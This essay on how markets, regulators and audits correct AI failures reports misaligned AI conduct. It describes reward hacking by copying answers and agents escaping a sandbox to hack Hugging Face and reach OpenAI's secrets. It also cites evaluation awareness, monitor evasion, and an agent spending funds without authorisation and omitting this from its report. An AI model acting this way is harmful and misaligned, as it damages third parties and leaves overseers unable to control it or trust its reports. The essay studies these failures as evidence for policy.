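Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI tool has an 80% chance of being harmless and bringing a country $10 million a year, and a 20% chance of doing $50 million in net damage a year. Using it without knowing which is true has an expected value of 0.8 × $10 million − 0.2 × $50 million = −$2 million a year.

If a year of laboratory study would show whether the tool is harmful, the country should wait. It would avoid the expected loss of 2 million and could then use the tool only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 8 million a year. If only real use would show whether the tool is harmful, the country should start at once and withdraw it if it does damage, accepting an expected loss of 2 million in the first year for an expected gain of 8 million in each later year. If the country could never withdraw the tool, it shouldn't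 start, because it would expect to lose 2 million every year.

A small trial can satisfy both sides. If the country lets 1 per cent of the population use the tool for a year, the expected loss falls from $2 million to $20,000, and the country learns as much, provided the harm appears in small groups. For example, a chatbot that gives bad medical advice to a million people will also give it to ten thousand. A trial reveals less about harms that appear only at scale, as when half the hospitals in a country use the same model and all get misleading answers from it in the same week.

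Caution also has drawbacks. A draft of Gans (2024) cites Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo's finding that patenting on implants fell by 35 per cent after a possible extension of product liability. Some of the missing inventions would presumably have helped patients.

Developers usually learn the most from early trials, and they may not share what they learn. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) notes that laboratories often want to take a technology further than regulators do, so they have little reason to report their private beliefs truthfully. It concludes that a fixed tax on risky research, combined with a hard limit on the number of experiments, would best protect the public if the learning went as badly as possible. The limit matters because it works even when a laboratory is wrongly confident.

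### Failures that look like success

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, AI safety researcher John Wentworth describes how engineers ordinarily improve things by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. He thinks that if people can handle AI this way, they will probably survive, because they can usually fix problems they can see. He concludes that if AI does kill everyone, it will most likely be because this process failed, and he wants safety researchers to concentrate on those cases.

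The feedback loop could break if an AI improves too suddenly for anyone to correct it, or if it behaves well only while people are watching. Wentworth also worries about a less dramatic failure, in which developers reward a model whenever its answers look good to people, and so reward it for hiding problems as well as for avoiding them.

OpenAI has found evidence of something similar in its own training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents in one training run increasingly learned to probe and exploit their surroundings when their intended tools weren't working, and some received rewards for it. One agent was supposed to recreate a program, but got hold of the original, copied the answer and earned a reward for completing the task. Someone looking only at the scores would have thought the model was improving at its work.

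Testing gets harder if models can tell that they are being tested. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 with a system card, a document describing the model's abilities and risks. According to the card, as quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The two models scored about the same on most alignment tests, but Mowshowitz thinks equal scores mean developers are falling behind, because he expects the tests to become more misleading and the problem to get harder.

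Engineers who have only one chance with a very powerful AI can still learn by practising on weaker ones, and feedback is usually imperfect but still of some use. Hubinger and colleagues, for example, planted a hidden flaw in a model so that other researchers could try to detect it. Such practice helps to the extent that the weaker model resembles the stronger one, which is hard to check in advance.

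### What a delay costs

Even a visible failure can get out of hand if people respond late. Suppose the harm from some fault grows by 50 per cent each period, and correction removes 60 per cent of the harm that people have observed. If they act on the current figure, then

harm next period = 1.5 × harm now − 0.6 × harm now,

which is 0.9 times the present harm, so it shrinks by a tenth each period. If they act on what they saw two periods earlier, the second term uses the old and smaller figure. For the first two periods, they have nothing to act on.

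| Period | Acting at once | Acting two periods late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 150 |
| 2 | 81 | 225 |
| 3 | 73 | 278 |
| 4 | 66 | 326 |
| 5 | 59 | 354 |
| 6 | 53 | 365 |
| 7 | 48 | 352 |

The people in both columns respond equally strongly to the harm they see. The delay alone makes the harm grow to more than three and a half times its original size before it starts to fall. With a delay of one period, it would peak at 165, and with a delay of three periods, at nearly 2,200. If the damage became permanent above 300, the harm would never reach that level when people acted at once or one period late, but it would pass it in period 4 when they acted two periods late.

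Late correction can also overshoot. In the two-period case, people are still responding to the peak level of harm after most of the harm has gone, and by period 12 they are trying to remove more harm than exists. A government responding this late might restrict products that have already become safe.

Real harms don't grow at a fixed rate, and correction is delayed because somebody has to notice the failure, trace it, decide to act and carry out the repair. In the prospectus for its public share sale, quoted in *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026), Anthropic warns investors that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models advance faster than its ability to make them safe. The company also said that the damage from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic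 AI Incident*.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, and had switched off safeguards that normally stop them from trying. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, a set of computers cut off from the outside world, but they got out and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI (2026) believes they were looking for the answers to the test.

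OpenAI received warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. Axios reports that around the end of May, an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission and passing messages through an improvised noticeboard. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about similar activity, and the staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. The attack began less than two weeks later. OpenAI has since written that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

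Hugging Face's investigators traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The company's own staff detected and stopped the attack. They had help from a Chinese open-weight model, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Advocates of open release can fairly cite the model's help as evidence for their position.

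Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI found some stolen credentials during its own investigation and, on 20 July, asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already done so, and OpenAI realised that its agents were the attackers.

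By then the agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure. This happened on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. Axios reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's internal systems.

People had noticed smaller failures in May and June, before this episode, but nobody learned enough from them to stop the test. That weakens the argument an optimist could make that this episode was the small, early failure they had predicted. The argument has some support, since Hugging Face reported that the agents reached only five customer datasets, all apparently connected with such tests, and OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Hanson's proposal to make near misses expensive addresses the failure to act on earlier warnings. The staff on call in June might have stopped the test if letting it continue could have cost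 the company millions.

### What developers changed, and what happened next

Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed three break-ins at the end of July, which occurred during badly configured tests dating back to April. Meta said that one of its models had hacked an outside system during testing. The table compares the two best-documented episodes with a later escape at OpenAI.

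| | Hugging Face | Anthropic's three organisations | OpenAI's second escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 9–13 July 2026 | From April 2026 | 20 September 2026 |
| Who noticed | Hugging Face; OpenAI recognised its own agents a week later | Anthropic | OpenAI, reportedly within minutes |
| When the public heard | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | 30 July | Within a week |
| What the developer changed | Tighter controls and a pause in some training | A halt to external cyber tests and a pause in riskier training | An 11-day pause and no internet access for its most advanced models in training |

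After the July attack, OpenAI tightened its controls and accepted that this would slow its research. It shut down the research prototype involved, which it said it had never meant to release. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reports that in August the company paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the pause lasted two weeks and that the company kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

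California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that about three weeks after that run restarted, an agent again left its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. He alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours because nothing stopped it automatically. A court hasn't tested these claims. If they are right, OpenAI had become much faster at noticing such failures, since in July it took a week to recognise its own agents' work, but it had improved less at preventing them or stopping them once noticed.

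OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again. Before resuming on 1 October, it had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they succeeded. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that the agents had found previously unknown flaws and ways to reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said the agents had found no easy way to escape without its monitors detecting them.

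Learning from an exercise like this is much better than learning from an attack on a stranger, because the developer chooses when the failure happens and is watching for it. The exercise also helped outsiders. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), it uncovered a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying fault in February without knowing it was dangerous, but had not released a new version. They have since released one.

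It is hard to say how often similar accidents have happened. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Alerts Over 100 Organisations About Unauthorised AI Agent Activity* (2026) describes OpenAI's review of about 50 petabytes of data to work out what its agents did. According to California's complaint, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but had told investigators of more than 80, though a loss of control need not be a successful attack. The complaint also mentions alleged incidents involving the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. Hale's *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times* (2026) reports a case that allegedly lasted three months. The complaint's totals don't separate incidents before the July attack from those after it, so they can't show whether OpenAI's changes worked.

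### Who pressed the developers to act

Hugging Face did the most to expose the first accident. It detected the intruders, stopped them and told the public, which it could do because it is a technology company with its own security staff. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. Some of those organisations had probably noticed nothing, and victims who are unaware of such activity can't press the developer to change.

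Companies may also have learned from another company's accident to look for their own, as optimists describe. Anthropic's break-ins went back to April, but it disclosed them two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, and Meta's disclosure came soon afterwards. Meta did not become more cautious about everything, however. Chan and Ortutay (2026) point out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the company released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, within days of its own model's attack.

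Outside evaluators found problems that OpenAI had missed, but they depended on its permission. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the July attack. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI limited their investigation to 7 to 13 July, which excluded the warnings in May and June. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood found a weakness that could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this by late October. OpenAI has since announced wider access for four outside groups. Inc. Russia (2026) reports that one of them, Apollo Research, may study only models and training periods agreed in advance, and that OpenAI can still withhold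 material.

The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites five people who said that employees had warned the company's leaders about weak security since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. Some thought management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Their complaints were mostly about outsiders stealing the company's technology rather than agents escaping, but better isolation would help with both. One source said that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August, after the attack. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

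Journalists reported details that OpenAI had not volunteered, including how long the company took to tell Hugging Face. State attorneys general began asking for documents in August, and California sued in November. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a challenge every major AI laboratory has identified.

There is little sign that customers applied any pressure. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported in late September that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. A mid-August report had put it above $40 billion. These figures suggest that OpenAI's sales grew quickly in the weeks after the attack, but they are uncertain and may not measure revenue in the same way.

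Anthropic's prospectus reports revenue of about 16.3 billion dollars in the first half of 2026, but customers had not yet heard about its break-ins. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) gives a better indication of their reaction because its figures include two months after the disclosure. It reports that the number of customers paying at least 100,000 dollars a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to 30 September. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) notes that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, though a company growing so fast was likely to slow down anyway. Customers may have thought the accidents serious and still seen no reason to leave, since the agents had broken into other people's systems.

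Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) reports that the prospectus warned investors about what can go wrong when AI acts on its own, citing the recent security incidents as an example. Estimates of Anthropic's value fell from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week that autumn, but the drop followed the release of financial details and came during a worldwide fall in technology shares.

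### The model OpenAI held back

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned is the best evidence that ordinary commercial pressure can catch a failure in time. The release was due in October 2026. In late September the company called it off because the model had faults that directly hurt paying customers: it wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

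OpenAI held back its model, as Meta did when it delayed a Muse model, even though close competition with Anthropic for business customers gave it a strong reason to release. OpenAI had more than its customers to consider, because its agents had escaped for a second time only days earlier and several states were investigating it.

The delay lasted less than two months. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, the day after California sued. OpenAI said the model had beaten Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost.

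The new model may still not report honestly on its work. In October, *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* (Ofonagoro, 2026) described an OpenAI research agent that had spent test funds without authorisation and left the spending out of its report. According to the system card passages that Mowshowitz quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, to omit known obstacles when it reported on its work. Those passages don't compare it with the model OpenAI held back, so they don't show how much of the fault that stopped the October release OpenAI had fixed by November.

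## Have deliberate institutions corrected failures that markets left?

In the autumn of 2026, customers, state attorneys general and outside evaluators were all putting pressure on OpenAI, so nobody can tell from its conduct what public institutions achieve on their own. Some older industries offer clearer comparisons because a rule covered some firms but not similar ones.

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued that markets spend too little on invention, because it is risky and others can copy the results. He looked to governments and other non-commercial bodies to make up the shortfall. Demsetz was answering him when he demanded that economists judge markets against real governments. He called Arrow's approach the "nirvana approach", because those who take it treat any shortfall from an ideal as a reason for government to act, without asking what the remedy would cost or whether real officials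 would do better.

Defenders of markets have to meet the same standard. If they answer every regulator's blunder by describing well-informed customers, they are also comparing a real regulator with an imaginary market.

### Why real regulators disappoint

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually get the regulation they want and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a licensing rule earns each of five AI companies 20 million dollars a year and costs each of 100 million customers 2 dollars a year. The customers lose twice as much as the companies gain, but each loses too little to make lobbying against the rule worthwhile. Stigler pointed out that the American airline regulator had not let any new major airline start since Congress created it in 1938. Congress only began to dismantle those controls in 1978, so a bad institution can take even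 longer to correct than a bad product.

AI regulators also depend on companies for much of what they know. In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman concede that most of the people who understand AI best build and sell it, and that officials struggle to turn public demand for safe AI into technical requirements. Developers also change their products every few months. The US reporting threshold set in 2023 was already missing important improvements a year later. In January 2025, Donald Trump revoked the order that contained it.

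But Hadfield and Freedman think expertise is only part of the problem. A company that releases a risky model also decides which risks everyone else must accept, and its engineering skill gives it no particular right to do so. They note that private bodies have coordinated well on technical matters, as when American railways agreed on standard time zones, but have done much worse on questions outside their technical remit, such as misinformation on the internet. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that wants governments to license competing private inspectors of AI, so he has a stake in the conclusion that neither governments nor the private sector can manage alone.

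### Mines that had to report to investors

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded by adding a mine safety section to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about banks. The section covers mine owners that report to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator. The SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* rule requires them to include safety violations, legal actions and deaths in their regular reports to investors. American owners must also file a special report within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

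The government had been publishing the same records on a website since 2000, so the new law should have changed nothing if investors and managers were already using the site.

*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2016) compared 2,726 mines whose owners had to include safety records in their financial reports with 23,533 whose owners didn't, using data from 2002 to 2013. It measured how much more the first group improved than the second. As an invented example, suppose injuries per million hours fell from 10 to 8 in the first group and from 10 to 9.2 in the second. Better equipment and other laws presumably explain the fall to 9.2, so the estimated effect of the reports is the further fall to 8, a drop of 13 per cent.

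The study found that injuries fell by 13 per cent. Inspectors also issued about 11 per cent fewer citations per hour at the mines. The fall in injuries suggests that inspectors hadn't simply become more lenient once a citation could embarrass an owner in front of investors. The two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and had responded similarly to a 2006 mine-safety law that covered both. These checks make it fairly likely that the reports caused the improvement.

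The improvement also reduced coal miners' hourly output, which raised labour costs by about 0.9 per cent of revenue. Christensen and colleagues don't claim that the law was worth this cost, since that depends on how one values preventing the injuries.

Some of the pressure seems to have come from investors. When an owner reported an imminent danger, its shares fell 0.41 per cent on average, and mutual funds held less of its stock that quarter. Funds that promised socially responsible investment cut their holdings most. Managers may also have acted out of embarrassment, because senior executives now had to sign off on the safety record every quarter.

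Defenders of markets can therefore claim part of this success, but the investors were reacting to the findings of government inspectors, who visit underground mines at least four times a year and can order them to close. The law also made mine owners report serious violations whether or not they mattered to profits. Ordinary filings have no such requirement, which helps explain why the companies that Allmendinger and colleagues studied almost never mentioned their AI systems' harm to society. Congress could require AI companies to report every serious failure, but somebody would first have to find those failures, as the inspectors do in mines.

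### Companies that researchers named in public

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They used pictures of members of parliament, chosen to include many women and many people with darker skin. The software made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru sent the results to the companies that December and published them, naming the companies, in February 2018.

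*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. For each product, the table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Amazon | not tested | 31.4 |
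| Kairos | not tested | 22.5 |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within about seven months of receiving the results, and IBM did so in 66 days. Amazon and Kairos had no earlier scores, so they could have been improving too, but in August 2018 their gaps were about as large as those of the first three companies before the audit.

No law required the audit, and no authority could have fined the companies for ignoring it. Raji and Buolamwini think naming several competitors together helped, because none wanted to be left behind. This is a substantial point in favour of self-correction, because publicity and rivalry led the companies to fix a fault that mostly harmed people who were not the software's customers, and to do so faster than most legislatures pass a bill.

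Ordinary buying and selling hadn't exposed the fault, though. Two researchers went looking for it, and they had to build a new collection of photographs because the usual ones contained too few darker-skinned women. Their audit was voluntary, like a market transaction, but it was also deliberate, as an institution's work would be. It depended on the companies selling access to anyone, so outsiders couldn't have run such a test on the unreleased prototype that attacked Hugging Face.

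The repair also benefited the companies, because it made their software more accurate overall, by between 5.7 and 8.3 percentage points, and they could sell that improvement. By contrast, repairing xAI's Grok would have made it less appealing to the people who wanted it to undress strangers in images.

Companies may also repair only what outsiders are measuring. *Saving Face* (2020) found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps in guessing people's sex, the task on which researchers had publicly audited them. It suggests that audits may give companies no reason to improve at anything else. Companies can also choose measurements that make them look better. IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while the repeat audit found 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software assigned at least 99 per cent confidence.

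Making the software more accurate also did not settle whether the police should use it at all. San Francisco and several other cities decided to restrict or ban police use.

### Warnings that stopped meaning much

The SEC had less success with computer security. In October 2011 it published guidance on when companies should warn investors about cyberattacks. In *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, Li, No and Wang (2018) found that before the guidance, companies that included such a warning were more likely to report an attack later. According to Allmendinger and colleagues, this link weakened afterwards because companies began to include warnings regardless of their exposure.

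An invented example shows how more warnings can leave investors knowing less. Of 100 companies, 20 will suffer an attack. At first, 12 of those 20 include a warning, as do 18 of the other 80. An investor can then put the chance of an attack at 40 per cent (12 in 30) for a company with a warning and 11 per cent for one without. Then lawyers advise every company to add a warning, and 19 of the 20 and 76 of the 80 do so. The chance is now 20 per cent with or without a warning, so the warnings no longer help investors judge which companies are at greater risk, even though no company has lied.

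Investors could still learn something from the detail in companies' cybersecurity warnings, because Li and colleagues found that the length of the warnings was also related to later attacks. Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022), in *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, studied what companies wrote after a data breach, when managers have reason to reassess their defences, and concluded that the disclosures were informative.

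The mining law avoided most of this problem because it made owners report what inspectors had found. The 2011 guidance asked companies to describe what might go wrong, which a lawyer could do without knowing anything about the company's computers. The SEC eventually moved towards the mining approach. In 2018 the company formerly known as Yahoo agreed to pay $35 million for failing to tell investors about a huge breach. In 2023, twelve years after the guidance, the SEC adopted a rule that made companies report serious attacks within days of judging them material.

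This history matters for AI because most large American companies now name it as a risk. If they do so mainly because other companies do, investors will learn little from the warnings about which companies are careless.

### How a weak safety rule can reduce safety

A safety rule can also be worse than no rule. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) considers a case in which one company develops a general model and another adapts it for a particular use, such as answering patients' questions. The developer works on safety first, and the second company adds to that work. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product, and each pays for its own work.

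In the simplest version, with an equal split of the revenue, the profits are

developer's profit = ½ × final safety − (developer's safety work)²

app maker's profit = ½ × final safety − (app maker's safety work)².

Because the costs are squared, each extra bit of safety costs more than the last. Without a rule, each company does best by contributing 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5.

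Now suppose a regulator requires the app maker to deliver a safety level of at least 0.4, which the product already exceeds. The developer can then stop working on safety, because the law will force the app maker to reach 0.4 alone. The developer's share of the revenue falls from 0.25 to 0.2, but it saves 0.0625 in costs, so its profit rises. The product's final safety level falls by a fifth, to 0.4.

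| Rule | Developer's work | Final safety | Developer's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| App maker must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.5, app maker 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With these numbers, the rule backfires if the required level is between 0.375 and 0.5. The developer wouldn't exploit a lower requirement, because it would lose too much revenue by stopping. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, for any revenue split that gives both companies a share, some weak rule aimed only at the app maker will backfire.

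In the last row of the table, where the regulator sets a demanding minimum for both companies, safety doubles and both earn more. The companies couldn't have reached this result by agreement, because once the developer had done its share, the app maker would have profited by doing less than it had promised. With a law, the developer can rely on that promise. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this is one reason companies sometimes ask for regulation, a less cynical one than wanting a cartel.

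Tsoy studied similar rules and found no backfiring, and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simplified costs and their omission of competition between app makers and the details of bargaining over fees. How app makers respond to the developer is especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, an unregulated app maker adds 0.25 to the safety of whatever it receives, so a developer that stops working on safety ends up with a much less safe product and loses revenue. The rule protects the developer from most of that loss.

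Tsoy's travel agencies instead aim for a total amount of safety data. Suppose an agency wants the equivalent of 100 units. If the provider supplies 40, the agency adds 60, and if the provider supplies nothing, the agency adds all 100. A rule requiring 80 units gives the provider no new opportunity to leave the work to the agency, because it could already do so without the rule. If the rule requires 120, the agency has to buy more data, and the provider does at least as much as before because the agency will pay for help.

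Which model is closer to reality probably depends on the fault. A travel agency can correct its chatbot's refund terms without the developer's help, as in Tsoy's model. A hospital may be unable to make up for a developer's failure to test whether its AI model deceives people. Both economic models assume that the regulator can measure safety and enforce its rule perfectly, and neither covers people outside the transaction. Still, the risk of backfiring is a good reason to put duties on AI developers as well as on the firms that use their products.

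### What AI institutions add so far

Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that release new general-purpose models to document them and give information to the firms that build on them, which should make faults easier to trace. Developers of the most capable models must also test for serious risks and report serious incidents to the European Commission.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine a model, order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model, and impose a fine of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. A developer with sales of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 600 million, enough to make some expensive repairs worthwhile. But the powers are only a few months old, so there is no enforcement record yet. Models that were on sale before August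 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027. An order to withdraw a model also wouldn't remove copies of open weights that people have already downloaded.

The EU's rules may also do less than the mining law to inform the public. American mines improved when known facts reached a larger audience. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that companies supplying AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, will have to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Customers and investors may therefore never hear of some failures that officials know about. The EU has postponed most duties for such systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

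California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents to the state since January 2026. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about half an hour of revenue for a company with annual sales of $20 billion. The law therefore does more to help people notice failures than to make them expensive. California's lawsuit against OpenAI could eventually do both, but no court has ruled on it.

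Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits from 2028, so the law can't have an enforcement record before then. The audits could improve on voluntary testing if auditors look for faults that developers would rather not find. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and its successor within eleven weeks in 2026, so the first models audited under the law will probably be several generations newer than the ones legislators had in mind.

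Two California bills concern AI certifiers and auditors. In its 2025 version, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection from lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state and given people a way to report auditors' misconduct. California laws passed in 2026 don't normally take effect until January 2027, so neither bill could have corrected any failures yet.

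Protection from lawsuits could make careful inspection attractive to developers, but it could also weaken the condition about cost. Hadfield and Freedman describe an Ohio bill under which courts would presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a licensed inspector had verified its work. That seems fair if the inspector was thorough. But inspectors might be lenient because developers choose whom to hire, and the presumption would then make it harder for an injured person to win a case against a developer whose work was poorly checked.

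The White House Accord is voluntary, has no penalties and requires the least of companies. The face-analysis audit suggests that voluntary scrutiny can still work if auditors publish their findings and name the companies, because competitors and reporters can then use the findings. But Hadfield and Freedman warn that self-regulation can reduce political support for binding rules by making companies look accountable when they aren't. It is too early to know which of these effects the accord will have.

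No measure in force in the EU or California requires a developer to get official approval before releasing a general-purpose model. Catching a dangerous ability in time still depends largely on the developer's own tests.

### Rivals abroad

The most common objection to stricter rules is that foreign competitors won't follow them. The American vice president, JD Vance, warned at an international summit in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry". That May the House of Representatives voted to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the proposal never became law.

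In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, calls this argument the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts its aim, national security, and asks whether abandoning rules would achieve it. He says it would only if a country that moved faster kept its lead, rules slowed companies down considerably, and racing ahead made the country safer.

On the first point, he cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. A country that gives up safety rules for such an advantage may lose it within a year and still have no rules. On the second, he argues that clear rules can help companies by reducing uncertainty about their liability, and he cites research that found environmental regulation generally had small effects on competitiveness. His claim that environmental standards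 "created Tesla and BYD" goes too far, since subsidies and cheaper batteries also helped.

His third reply is that the dangers cross borders. If every country drops its safeguards, more people will be able to use AI to spread disinformation or design biological weapons, and they can attack the country that led the race as easily as any other. In the longer run, he expects racing countries to deploy systems that nobody can control, and an American lead wouldn't protect Americans if one of their own systems escaped.

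The best answer to Abiri uses his own evidence that rivals catch up quickly. If the leading country is four months ahead, a rule that delays its developers by two weeks preserves most of the lead, but one that delays them by six months puts them two months behind. Even a country that doesn't expect to stay ahead forever could worry about this, because it may fear what a rival might do while in front. A brief lead could also become a lasting one if AI begins to speed up AI research, so past experience of rivals catching up may be a poor guide.

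This answer is strong against one country limiting the pace of its own research, since rivals in Gan's model respond by only partly matching the slowdown. It is much weaker against rules that take little time to follow. If a duty to publish serious AI failures burdened developers as little as the mining law burdened mine owners, it would hardly affect who was ahead. A government can also make a company pay for the harm it does to teenagers in Tennessee without slowing its research on new models.

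National rules can also bind foreign companies. The EU's duties apply to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, so an American or Chinese company that wants European customers has to meet them. But the Commission would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign laboratory that has no offices or customers in Europe and posts its model's weights online.
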